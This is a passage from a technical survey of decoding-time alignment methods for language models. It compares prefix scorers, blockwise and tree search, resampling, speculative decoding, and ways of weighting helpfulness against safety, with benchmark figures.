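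Both versions are less accurate than the reward model they learn from. On Anthropic's test pairs, CD-FUDGE agreed with the annotators 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, compared with 71% for the PaLM 2-XXS reward model. Guessing would get 50%, so the prefix scorers lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over chance. The replies in this test were finished, so a perfect prefix scorer would have reproduced the reward model's scores. Accuracy may be even lower on unfinished replies.

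Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data was the cause. A change of data may also have contributed, because the prefix scorers were trained on replies to Reddit conversations, while the reward model was trained on Anthropic's own preference pairs. Using these scorers to choose individual tokens did little for helpfulness and harmlessness, but using them to choose longer blocks worked better.

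In theory, the value of a prefix depends on the base model, so a new base model needs a new scorer. The successful transfer between PaLM 2 models suggests that closely related models can share one.

### Writing the reward as a sum of token log-probabilities

GenARM, from Xu and colleagues, builds token rewards into the reward model. The scorer is a second language model with its own next-token probabilities, p, and the reward of a reply is

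r(reply) = sum over t of log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, with a fixed scale s:

loss = −log σ(s × (r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

The loss still compares only whole replies, but the problem of arbitrary prefix scores largely disappears. The probabilities must sum to 1 at every step, so the scorer can't postpone the whole reward to the last token or give a token a reward of 50. Xu and colleagues prove that every reward function equals exactly one sum of this kind, up to a constant for each prompt, so the rewards of all possible replies determine the rewards of their tokens.

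To write text, GenARM adds the two models' log-probabilities:

score(v) = log base(v | prefix) + w × log p(v | prefix)

Each model runs once per token, since a language model outputs probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once. Training took 12,162 seconds, about 4% longer than the 11,722 seconds for a standard full-reply reward model of the same size, on the same data and hardware.

The main test used the LLaMA-7B model from the ARGS experiments, with GPT-4 judging replies to 300 HH-RLHF prompts.

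| GenARM against | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

Transfer-Q continues each candidate before scoring it. GenARM's margin over DPO is too small to show that GenARM is better, but ARGS lost heavily to the same DPO model.

GenARM can also use a small scorer to guide a much larger base model. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on UltraFeedback and used it to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared these with DPO-trained versions of the same models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the replies. In comparisons against replies from Tulu 2 7B, GenARM scored higher than DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement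 without training the 70-billion-parameter model.

The comparison with best-of-16 is less settled, because the ranking depends on the opponent and on whether the benchmark corrects for length. GenARM beat best-of-16 head to head at every size. But when each method faced GPT-4, best-of-16 had the higher length-corrected win rate, and GenARM had the higher uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's shorter replies, which the correction favours.

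### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

RAD, PARGS and the usual form of CD run the scorer on each candidate. A scorer that takes the prefix and outputs a score for every possible next token needs only one run per step. GenARM and SyRuP's learned reward work this way. FaRMA, from the 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues, uses the same design with a different training target.

Its name stands for Faster Reward Model for Alignment. The score of a prefix is supposed to equal the reward of the best reply that could follow. Training alternates between two losses. One is the Bradley-Terry loss on finished pairs. The other ties each prefix to its best next token:

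loss = ½ × (V(prefix) − max over v of V(prefix + v))²

If this second loss were zero everywhere, adding the best next token to a prefix would leave its score unchanged, and so on to the end of the best reply. An ordinary reward model would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary to find the highest-scoring next token.

Rashid and colleagues motivate this target with two counterexamples. In the first, which concerns PARGS, the data contain three comparisons. The best reply beats reply B, and B beats each of two poor replies that share a prefix with the best one. That prefix wins only one of the three comparisons, so PARGS scores it below B's prefix. In the second, which concerns CD, the base model would follow one prefix with a reply worth 6 or −6, with equal probability, and would always follow another with a reply worth 4. CD scores the prefixes by their averages, 0 and 4, so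 it chooses the second, which can't lead to the best reply. FaRMA would score them 6 and 4.

On TL;DR with Llama-3.2-1B, FaRMA's average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for CD and 0.98 without guidance. PPO also scored 2.05, and DPO scored 2.08. FaRMA took about a sixth as long as the other three guided methods. On HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, but the difference is within the error for 50 samples. With a scorer half the size, the reward fell to 1.41, closer to the 1.18 scored without guidance.

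Taking the maximum of tens of thousands of estimated values often selects one that the scorer has overestimated, and FaRMA's second loss passes that error back to earlier prefixes.

One-pass scorers are also less flexible. They condense the prefix into a list of d numbers and compute each token's score from that list and a fixed list for the token. If the scores are put in a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token, every row is a combination of the same d patterns at most, which means the table's rank is at most d. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows some combinations of first name and surname and blocks others, so that the right scores for surnames change with every first name. If there are more names than d, a one-pass scorer can't represent the rule exactly. A scorer that reads each candidate can, because it processes the candidate and the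 prefix together through all its layers. Troshin and colleagues note that GenARM's theorem assumes a scorer without this limit.

For toxicity and sentiment, the limit hardly matters. The scores that RAD had learned fitted within it, so Troshin and colleagues built a one-pass version with the formula

score(v | prefix) = b(prefix) + Δ(prefix, v)

Here b is a baseline for the text so far, and Δ is the change from adding the new token. Only Δ affects which token is chosen, because b is the same for every candidate. During training, an extra penalty pushes Δ towards zero for random tokens, so that the scorer leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged where there is little evidence.

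When this version was trained to copy RAD's scores, it matched RAD's balance of low toxicity and fluency with GPT-2 Large and with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. It did slightly better than RAD on sentiment. Training it directly on the labels worked slightly less well, perhaps because the same short prefix occurs with conflicting labels, which RAD's scores already average. These results may not carry over to other kinds of preference. Troshin and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues in which scoring candidates separately worked better than scoring them all in one pass.

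### Finishing each candidate before scoring it

A full-reply reward model can also be kept as it is and given finished text. For each candidate token, the base model writes the rest of the reply, and the reward model scores the result. This removes the need for a prefix scorer, but a single continuation gives only a noisy estimate of how good the token is. The method also takes a great deal of compute. With 10 candidates at each step, a 128-token reply would require about 81,000 tokens of trial continuations.

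Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with Transfer-Q (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which continues each candidate before scoring it. To save time, Transfer-Q's program wrote only 20 more tokens per candidate, so the reward model was often still judging unfinished text. Even so, a 128-token reply took 131 seconds, compared with 7 for GenARM. Transfer-Q's poor result against GenARM reflects these shortened continuations and doesn't show how well complete ones would work.

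### What remains inexact

Even a prefix scorer that predicts its target perfectly may not give the exact steered distribution over whole replies. For a single token, the exact rule's sum over continuations comes to

steered(v | prefix) = base(v | prefix) × E[exp(w × r)] / Z

where E is the average over the base model's continuations after v. In logarithms, the exact amount to add to a token's log-probability is log E[exp(w × r)]. CD adds w × E[r] instead.

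Suppose one token leads to a certain reward of 1, while another leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average reward is 1 in both cases, so at w = 1 CD adds 1 to each. The exact rule also adds 1 to the first token, but it adds log((1 + e²)/2), about 1.43, to the second, which favours the second token by a factor of about 1.5.

The difference arises because steering continues after the token. If the uncertain token comes next, later steering at w = 1 raises the chance of the reward of 2 from 50% to 88%, but CD averages rewards as if the base model will write the rest of the reply without steering. CD is still exact for the objective that Mudgal and colleagues set, which weighs the gain in average value from one token against the KL divergence at that step, but this differs from the objective for whole replies.

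Dividing the exact amount by w puts it on the same scale as the reward:

| w | Average (CD) | Exact | Maximum (FaRMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.86 | 2 |

The average is nearly right when guidance is weak, and the maximum is nearly right when it is very strong. In the counterexample to CD, the exact rule ranks the prefix that leads to 6 or −6 above the one that leads to a certain 4 only when w is above about 0.34. Below that, it ranks the certain 4 higher, as CD does. FaRMA's target also doesn't account for how unlikely the base model is to write the best reply.

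Exact values would also keep steering from counting the reward again at every token. If the scores were exact and the procedure considered every possible next token, normalising at each step would subtract the previous prefix's score as the new one was added, leaving only the final reward. With other scores, this cancellation is incomplete.

PARGS departs from the exact rule in another way. Rashid and colleagues prove that its probability for the next token is proportional to a ratio of two steered distributions. The numerator is the best distribution over texts of length i, with the prefix score as the reward, and the denominator is the best distribution over texts of length i − 1. In general, the two don't come from a single distribution over whole replies. Rashid and colleagues accept this because the rule is quick to compute. Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead train functions to approximate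 the exact sums.

GenARM proves that its form of reward can produce any distribution over whole replies that an ordinary reward could. The proof applies to the formula for whole replies, but the sampler normalises at each token, which can give different probabilities. Suppose that w = 1 and that the base model and the scorer each give tokens A and B a probability of 0.5. Two words can follow A. The base model gives each 0.5, and the scorer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Two words can also follow B, and both models give them 0.9 and 0.1. The sampler picks A half the time. Under the whole-reply formula, A has a probability of only 0.38, because the two models agree more closely about what follows B, and the sampler can't take that into account when it picks between A and B.

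Errors in the scorer probably matter more in practice than these differences between formulas. CD's prefix scorers misjudged 37% of pairs of finished texts, and a better formula would not have corrected those errors.

### Choosing a scorer

The choice depends mainly on the available data and on whether the scorer can share the base model's vocabulary. One-pass scorers need a score for each of the base model's tokens. Scorers that read each candidate as text don't have this restriction, so RAD's GPT-2 scorer could guide LLaMA.

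| Situation | Suitable scorer | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with numerical labels, such as toxicity | RAD, or its one-pass version if k is large | The evidence comes from attributes that show early in a text |
| Preference pairs and a shared vocabulary | GenARM | w needs tuning for each pair of models |
| Preference pairs and different vocabularies | PARGS | It did well on summaries but not on dialogue |
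| A trusted reward model and many replies to learn from | CD-Q, or CD-FUDGE if the replies come from the base model | The scorer may be much less accurate than the reward model |
| A trusted reward model and no budget for training | Best-of-n | The user waits for all n replies |

When the training data consists of preference pairs, GenARM is the most reasonable first choice. It matched DPO on dialogue, where PARGS fell well short, and it is the best-supported option when the base model is too large to train. FaRMA is a fast alternative with good results on summaries, but its tests used base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Rashid and colleagues compared GenARM with FaRMA or PARGS, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

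Before using a new scorer, developers can test it with little compute by cutting the replies in held-out preference pairs at several lengths and measuring how often it ranks the preferred reply higher. Accuracy should rise with length and, on finished replies, come close to that of a full-reply reward model. If it doesn't, best-of-n sampling with the full-reply model is probably a better use of the same data.

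## Whether to score tokens, blocks or whole replies

Blockwise selection scores the text every few dozen tokens, so it lies between token-level guidance and best-of-n. The choice among the three affects quality, the delay before the reader sees any text, and the amount of computation.

### How blockwise selection works

Mudgal and colleagues proposed blockwise selection as a second way to use their prefix scorers. It has two settings: the number of candidate blocks (K) and the block length in tokens (M).

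1. The base model writes K continuations of the prefix by ordinary sampling, each M tokens long.
2. The prefix scorer scores the text so far with each block attached.
3. The procedure keeps the block with the highest score and discards the rest.
4. The kept block joins the prefix, and the steps repeat until a kept block ends the reply.

With K = 4 and M = 32, a 128-token reply takes four rounds, in which the base model writes 16 blocks, or 512 tokens. If M equals the length of the whole reply, there is only one round, and the method is the same as best-of-n.

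The procedure has no guidance strength, w, to set. Instead, K controls how strongly the scores influence the text. The base model's probabilities still matter, because an unlikely block rarely appears among the candidates. Only the order of the scores counts, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which block is chosen. Developers therefore don't have to retune a weight for each pair of models, as they do with ARGS. But the procedure still selects overrated blocks, and a larger K makes it more likely that the candidates include one.

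Choosing block by block needs fewer candidates than choosing among whole replies. Suppose a reply has four blocks, each of which independently turns out well half the time, and the scorer always recognises a good one. On average, only one reply in 16 has four good blocks, so best-of-4 finds one 23% of the time. Blockwise selection with four candidates per block (K = 4) gets each block right 94% of the time and all four right 77% of the time. Best-of-n would need 23 replies to do as well. In practice the advantage is smaller, since scorers make mistakes and the quality of a block often depends on what follows.

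### How far the text can move from the base model

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Let u be the share of the base model's replies that score lower than a given reply. That reply wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning replies. The average of log u over those replies is −1/n, so the divergence comes to log n − (n − 1)/n. It equals this bound if every single reply is very improbable, and is lower otherwise.

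Each round of blockwise selection is a small best-of-n, and the divergences of the rounds add up:

KL(steered ‖ base) ≤ number of blocks × (log K − (K − 1)/K)

For K = 4, the expression in brackets is 0.636 nats. A 128-token reply then has these limits:

| Block length | Number of blocks | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens (best-of-4) | 1 | 0.64 |
| 32 tokens | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 tokens | 16 | 10.2 |
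| 1 token | 128 | 81 |

These figures are upper bounds, and for single tokens the bound is very loose. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. If the scorer rates the likely token higher, choosing the best of four samples gives a divergence of 0.05 nats from the base model. If it rates the unlikely one higher, four samples include that token only 19% of the time, and the divergence is 0.12 nats. Both are far below the bound of 0.636. Many steps in ordinary text are at least this predictable, so the real total for single tokens would be well under 81.

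### The Controlled Decoding experiments

Mudgal and colleagues tested all three units on PaLM 2-XXS, which was both the base model and the starting point for the scorers. They compared how much each method gained at a given KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-n and blockwise selection, they plotted an upper bound on the divergence, so these two methods may look further from the base model than they were. They considered only divergences below 10 nats, because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

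The first experiment rewarded long replies. A program can count tokens exactly, so the proxy reward matches the true reward. Blockwise selection with the CD-Q scorer and K = 6 produced about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. The KL bound is 0.96 nats per block for K = 6 and 2.93 nats per reply for n = 50, so the two methods have the same bound when a reply has about three blocks. The noisier CD-FUDGE scorer did much worse at choosing blocks. Token-level guidance with either scorer had a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO.

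The methods ranked differently when the goal was helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared the replies with those of the unguided model. Token-level guidance gained little, blockwise selection gained substantially more, and best-of-n did best. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise selection beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-n.

These results don't prove that whole replies are the best unit, because the methods used different scorers. Best-of-n ranked replies with the original reward model, which was more accurate than the prefix scorers trained from it. When the scorer was accurate, as CD-Q was for length, blocks matched whole replies with far fewer samples.

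Smaller blocks also gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. This may be partly because the graph plots a bound on the divergence. With K = 4 and 128-token replies, halving the block length from 32 to 16 tokens raises the plotted value from 2.5 to 5.1 nats, whatever the actual divergence. Mudgal and colleagues didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-n would disappear.

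In the transfer tests, CD-Q chose blocks for two other base models, PaLM 2-S with length as the reward and PaLM 2-XS with helpfulness and harmlessness as the reward. It matched best-of-n on both tasks, although with its own base model it had done worse than best-of-n on helpfulness and harmlessness.

A scorer can also guide a model that has already had preference training. Blockwise selection with K = 8 on a DPO-trained model did about as well as K = 32 on the model without DPO, at a total KL divergence of about 5 nats, half of it from DPO. With four candidates on the DPO model, blockwise selection and best-of-n improved helpfulness and harmlessness equally, and scoring blocks reduced waiting time.

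### Delay and computation

The three approaches differ in where they use compute. The table covers a 128-token reply, excluding the prompt, and a scorer that reads from left to right and can reuse its work on earlier tokens.

| | Token-level, k = 10 | Blockwise, K = 4, M = 32 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the base model writes | 128 | 512 | 1,280 |
| Calls to the scorer | 1,280 | 16 | 10 |
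| Tokens the scorer reads | 1,280 | 512 | 1,280 |
| Tokens per candidate before the reader sees text | 1 | 32 | 128 |

The base model can write candidate blocks in parallel, so the reader waits roughly as long as it takes to write one block. A long essay then appears steadily, whereas scoring whole replies leaves the screen blank until the end. Token-level guidance shows text soonest, but every token has to wait for the scorer.

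How much computation token-level guidance adds depends on the size of the scorer relative to the base model. Rashid and colleagues estimate the extra computation as k times the scorer's size divided by the base model's size. With k = 10, their scorer added 4.3 times the base model's computation when it guided GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times when it guided the much larger Llama-2-7b. They estimate that best-of-10 adds 9 times the base model's computation in both cases.

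Those figures need two corrections, which have opposite effects on the comparison. The figure of 9 leaves out the work of scoring ten replies, which by the same method would bring the extra computation to 13.3 and 9.5 times. The estimates for token-level guidance assume that the scorer processes only the new token for each candidate. But the scorer was based on DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, so a new token changes its results for all the earlier ones. It would have to reprocess the text for every candidate, which takes much more computation.

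Measured times vary just as widely. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS with k = 10 took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model and produced a 6.8% higher reward. They suggest narrowing the gap with a smaller reward model or parallel scoring. One-pass scorers, such as the one Kim and colleagues attach to the base model, remove the factor of k.

### Blocks that end at natural breaks

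Fixed-length blocks often end mid-sentence, where a reward model trained on finished replies is least reliable. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the base model's uncertainty to choose where each block ends. Its method, CARDS, ends a block when the entropy of the next-token probabilities passes a threshold. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible, so it tends to be low within a phrase and higher at the start of a new one. CARDS also caps blocks at a maximum length, for example 32 tokens.

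CARDS then writes one block at a time and decides whether to keep it. The chance of keeping a block is

exp(w × (reward − threshold)), or 1 if the reward is above the threshold

At w = 2, a block that scores 0.5 below the threshold has a 37% chance of being kept. If a block is rejected, the base model writes another from the same prefix. Easy passages therefore need one attempt and difficult ones several, whereas ordinary blockwise selection always writes K candidates for each block. The threshold rises through the reply because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

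Li and colleagues compared CARDS with other methods on LLaMA-7B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts. Call counts are averages per reply, and each call to the base model generates one token. TreeBoN is a tree search that keeps the most promising partial replies and branches from them.

| Method | Base model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes per 100 replies | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | not reported | not reported | not reported | 5.26 |
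| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 | 5.80 |
| Token-level (RAD/ARGS) | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 | 5.82 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 | 6.05 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 | 6.28 |

Token-level guidance took almost as long as best-of-20 here because it scored 40 candidates per token with a reward model that needed a lot of compute. It made twice as many calls in total, so the number of calls is only a rough guide to speed. CARDS took about a third as long as either method. Its speed advantage over TreeBoN was smaller, at about 21%.

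The quality results favour blocks over whole replies, whereas Mudgal and colleagues found the reverse for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorers may explain the difference. CARDS kept the full-reply reward model but gave it text that ended at a natural break, and Li and colleagues found the model almost as accurate on such text as on finished replies. Rashid and colleagues had cut summaries at fixed fractions of their length and found that reward scores agreed with people no better than chance. These results could both be right if where the text is cut matters more than how much of it is scored. However, CARDS had only a small lead in quality on Mistral 7B, where GPT-4 gave it 7.65, compared with 7.58 for TreeBoN, 7.57 for token-level guidance and 7.45 for best-of-20.

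### How small scoring errors compound

In a 128-token reply, small biases in each of the 128 token choices can add up to a large one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this accumulation for a scorer that estimates the average of exp(w × r), as the exact token-level rule requires.

In their first example, the base model writes A, B or C with equal probability, and an acceptable reply contains no C, so the correct distribution gives A and B equal chances at every step. Suppose the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in A by 10%. The probability of A then rises from 50% to 52.4%. In a reply of 100 letters, this adds about two As to the expected 50, which is hard to notice because chance typically shifts the count by five. In a reply of 10,000 letters, it adds 238 As, while chance typically shifts the count by 50, so almost every reply of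 that length has too many As.

In the second example, the scorer is accurate but one token late. Its score reflects whether the previous token was good, but all candidates for the next token get the same score. Token-level guidance therefore has no effect, however large w is.

Blocks reduce both problems. If the procedure samples 32-letter blocks in proportion to their scores, the first scorer's bias affects only the last letter of each block, and the late scorer can evaluate 31 of the 32. This may be another reason why token-level guidance gained little in the PaLM 2 experiments while the same scorers worked better on blocks.

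Errors don't compound in this way if the scores are consistent, meaning that each prefix's score equals the average score of its possible next prefixes, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Even if consistent scores mispredict the reward, they exactly predict some other reward, and the steered text fits that one. Scorers trained by regression to predict rewards, like those of Mudgal and colleagues, aren't guaranteed to be consistent.

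### Resampling and backtracking

Ordinary blockwise selection must build on every block it keeps, even if later scores show that the block was a mistake. Two families of methods loosen this restriction.

Sequential Monte Carlo works on several partial replies at once. After each token, it updates the weight of every partial reply according to how much its score rose or fell. From time to time it resamples, drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights. If four partial replies have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the new set of four contains on average 1.6 copies of the first and 0.4 of the last. Copies of better replies thus tend to replace those that have gone wrong.

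In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train scores for resampling partial replies. These "twist functions" estimate the total future reward from a prefix, and the paper notes that the prefix scorers in controlled decoding do the same job. The final weights include the exact reward of the finished reply, which can correct for errors in the earlier scores if there are enough partial replies. With only a few, resampling may already have removed the beginnings of the best replies, and those that remain may all share one opening.

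Resampling can also happen after each block, as in *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which treats token-by-token resampling as the case with one token per block. The block length determines when the method compares partial replies, but it doesn't affect the target distribution over whole replies. In blockwise selection, changing the block length does change the distribution that the method samples from.

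Rohatgi and colleagues propose backtracking instead. Their algorithm, VGB, works on a single reply and can delete its last token as well as add one. At each step it chooses at random between these moves, with the following weights:

- adding token v: base(v | prefix) × score(prefix + v)
- deleting the last token: score(prefix)

If the scores are consistent, the weights for all the possible additions sum to the weight for deletion, so the algorithm deletes the last token half the time. But suppose a prefix scored 0.6 and its continuations average only 0.2, which suggests that the last token was a mistake. The chance of deleting it is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This lets the method use a scorer that detects mistakes one token late.

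Errors in the prefix scores cancel because they affect moves in both directions equally. If a prefix is overrated, the algorithm is more likely to reach it from the shorter prefix before it, but also more likely to go back by deletion. In the long run, the algorithm spends time at each finished reply in proportion to that reply's probability under the best steered distribution. The proof requires the exact reward for finished replies and prefix scores that are wrong by no more than a fixed factor. If the prefix scores are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker, but the method still gives a reasonable probability to most of the replies it should produce.

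Backtracking adds many steps. Because the algorithm moves back and forth, the number of steps grows with at least the square of the length, which is 16,384 for 128 tokens. Dividing the same text into four blocks and moving by block would reduce the square to 16, though each step would take more computation. Backtracking also conflicts with showing text as the model writes it, because the system can't take back words the reader has already seen.

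The experiments were small. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write balanced sequences of brackets, then had it complete unusual ones. No setting of blockwise selection beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. The settings went up to 32 candidate blocks, which took about as many base model queries as VGB. In another test, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB came closer than token-level sampling to the correct distribution of lengths, by about two standard errors, and did about equally well on the other two measures. It also wrote more coherent sentences, as rated by GPT-4o mini, when the rule was to avoid the letter "e".

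All these tasks have rules that a program can check. For helpfulness, a reward model scores the finished reply. Backtracking and resampling can correct for differences between the prefix scorer and that reward model, but not for the reward model's own errors. If the reward model scores a certain kind of reply too highly, a better sampler will produce that kind more reliably.

### Tree search

Tree search explores several continuations before choosing one. The simplest form is beam search, which keeps the few best partial replies after each step and extends all of them, so one that ranks second now can still end up ranked first. Mudgal and colleagues look only one block ahead, because deeper search with a large language model takes too much computation.

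*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares some of these options on mathematics. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a process reward model, trained on judgements of individual reasoning steps, scored each step. The base model solved 73.8% of the 500 problems in the MATH500 benchmark without guidance. Blockwise selection with one reasoning step per block reached 75.8% with K = 8 and 76.0% with K = 16. Beam search reached 78.2% with four beams and did no better with eight. With only 500 problems, chance could explain beam search's two-point lead over blockwise selection, though four-beam search was also slightly ahead on two other benchmarks. Best-of-16 over whole solutions reached 82.2%, but it used a scorer with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

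For dialogue, TreeBoN's results in the comparison by Li and colleagues suggest that searching over blocks can be faster and better than best-of-20. RAIN, a tree search in which the language model evaluates its own text, scored 5.84 on LLaMA-7B, close to best-of-20. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the number of beams from block to block. But more search doesn't always improve results. Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search can fail even with a perfect scorer, and that methods designed to maximise reward sometimes get less reward than methods designed to sample from the steered distribution.

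### Letting a small model write first

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one write a draft, which the large model checks. The usual version leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. Reward-guided versions use a reward model's score to decide which parts of the draft to keep.

In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding*, a small model writes one reasoning step and a process reward model scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the step stays. Otherwise, a large model writes that step. With Qwen2.5-Math models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, this method solved 88.0% of MATH500, compared with 85.6% for the large model alone, and used about a quarter of the computation. The average gain over six benchmarks was 0.9 points. In a test with smaller models, the small model solved 48% of the problems without help. Scoring adds little computation because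 a solution has only about 18 steps.

The method did less well on open-ended requests. Llama-3.2-1B wrote the drafts, Llama-3.1-8B corrected them, and a full-reply reward model scored each paragraph. The combination won 18.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while the 8B model alone won 24.5% and the 1B model 7.1%. The threshold had little tuning, and a reward model trained only on full replies is also poorly suited to choosing which paragraphs to keep.

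This method mixes text from two models and doesn't aim to match the larger model's steered distribution. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) presents a method that aims to match that distribution. It takes candidates from a small model and uses a soft form of best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with a probability that rises with its reward. It was more accurate than reward-guided speculative decoding on reasoning benchmarks and reduced total response time by up to 28%.

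### From benchmarks to deployed systems

Mudgal and colleagues tested transfer between base models because a company may replace its base model often and want to avoid retraining the scorer each time. Their results come from benchmarks rather than a deployed system, and they describe their own study of speed and delay as narrow. Running one request at a time also doesn't show how well a method handles many requests together, which is how servers usually process them. This is easy when every block has the same length, but CARDS ends its blocks at different points in different replies. Li and colleagues leave open how to run it on many requests at once without losing accuracy.

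## Balancing relevance, helpfulness and safety

A reward model gives each reply a single score, but developers usually want replies to be relevant, helpful and safe, and these aims sometimes conflict.

### What each criterion means and how researchers measure it

Relevance means that the reply addresses the prompt. ARGS has no reward for relevance, so only the base model's log-probability keeps the text on topic, and that protection weakens as w rises. Khanov and colleagues measured relevance only through their coherence score, which is a rough measure because a reply that merely repeats the question would score well.

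Helpfulness means the reply does what the user asked, and safety (or harmlessness) means it doesn't cause or assist harm. Researchers usually measure both with separate reward models or with a language model as judge. Refusals complicate the measurement because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar et al., 2026) therefore counts refusals separately. The safest method in its tests was MOD, which mixes the next-token probabilities of several specially trained models. MOD scored 0.991 out of 1 for safety, but it refused 66.6% of the prompts and scored only 0.348 for quality, an average of general quality, relevance and helpfulness.

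Helpfulness and safety can share one score, as in the reward model that Mudgal and colleagues used. This is simple, but the annotators' choices then set the balance between the two. A useful but dangerous reply may also get the same score as a safe but useless one. Separate scores require separate labels, which datasets such as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF provide, and somebody then has to decide how to combine the scores.

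### Weighted sums

The usual way to combine scores is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. When the safety model measures harm, its output is a cost, and the sum becomes

combined score = reward − λ × cost

where λ is the price put on harm. Steering then uses the combined score in place of the reward.

Suppose the base model has written three replies to the same prompt:

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
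|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | **2.0** | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | **1.3** | 1.2 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | **1.5** |

Reply A wins until λ reaches about 0.46, B wins from there to 0.75, and C wins above that.

One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The replies that no other reply dominates form the Pareto front. A, B and C are all on it, because any of them with a higher reward also has a higher cost.

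A weighted sum can't select every reply on the front. For example, a reply D with a reward of 1.7 and a cost of 1.0 would be on the front, because no other reply dominates it. But a weighted sum would never select D, because A scores higher than D whenever λ is below 0.6, and B scores higher than D whenever λ is above 0.375. D would still be the best choice if no reply were allowed a cost above 1. If the limit applied only to the average cost, a mixture of 62% A and 38% B would do better than D, with an average reward of 1.77. Using a weighted sum therefore sacrifices no reward when the limit is on average cost, but most replies in this mixture have a cost of 1.5.

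### How to compare two fronts

To compare steering methods, researchers run each one at a range of weights and plot the average scores at each weight. They often report the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that the plotted points dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. With a reference point at reward 0 and cost 2, replies A, B and C dominate an area of 3.42. Adding D increases it to 3.57. Moving the reference point to cost 3 increases the area for A, B and C alone from 3.42 to 5.42. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only if they use the same reward models, prompts and reference point.

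Hypervolume also can't show whether the weights had the intended effect, because it ignores which weights produced which point. Researchers use the mean inner product to check this. They multiply each average score by its weight, add the results for each setting of the weights, and average these sums over all the settings. If a method scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness with weights of 0.5 each, that setting contributes 3. The measure depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, so percentage improvements in it mean little.

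### A separate scorer for each criterion

Xu and colleagues extended GenARM to several criteria by training one scorer for each. The rule multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by those of every scorer:

steered(v | prefix) ∝ base(v | prefix) × p₁(v | prefix)^w₁ × p₂(v | prefix)^w₂

In logarithms this is a weighted sum. Suppose a user makes a doubtful request and the reply could start with "First" or "Sorry".

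| Token | Base model | Helpfulness scorer | Harmlessness scorer | Total at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total at weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | −0.5 | −0.4 | −2.5 | **−1.95** | −2.58 |
| "Sorry" | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.3 | −2.65 | **−2.14** |

If the two weights sum to 1, "Sorry" scores highest when the helpfulness weight is below about 0.32. A small change in the weights near that value turns an answer into a refusal.

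Xu and colleagues trained the two scorers on PKU-SafeRLHF and used them to guide Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared the guided and unguided models' replies to 500 prompts, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between the two criteria than Rewarded Soups, which trains one language model per criterion and averages their weights. It did about as well as reinforcement learning on the combined reward, which needs a new training run for each weighting of the criteria. The same 7-billion-parameter scorers could also guide Alpaca-65B.

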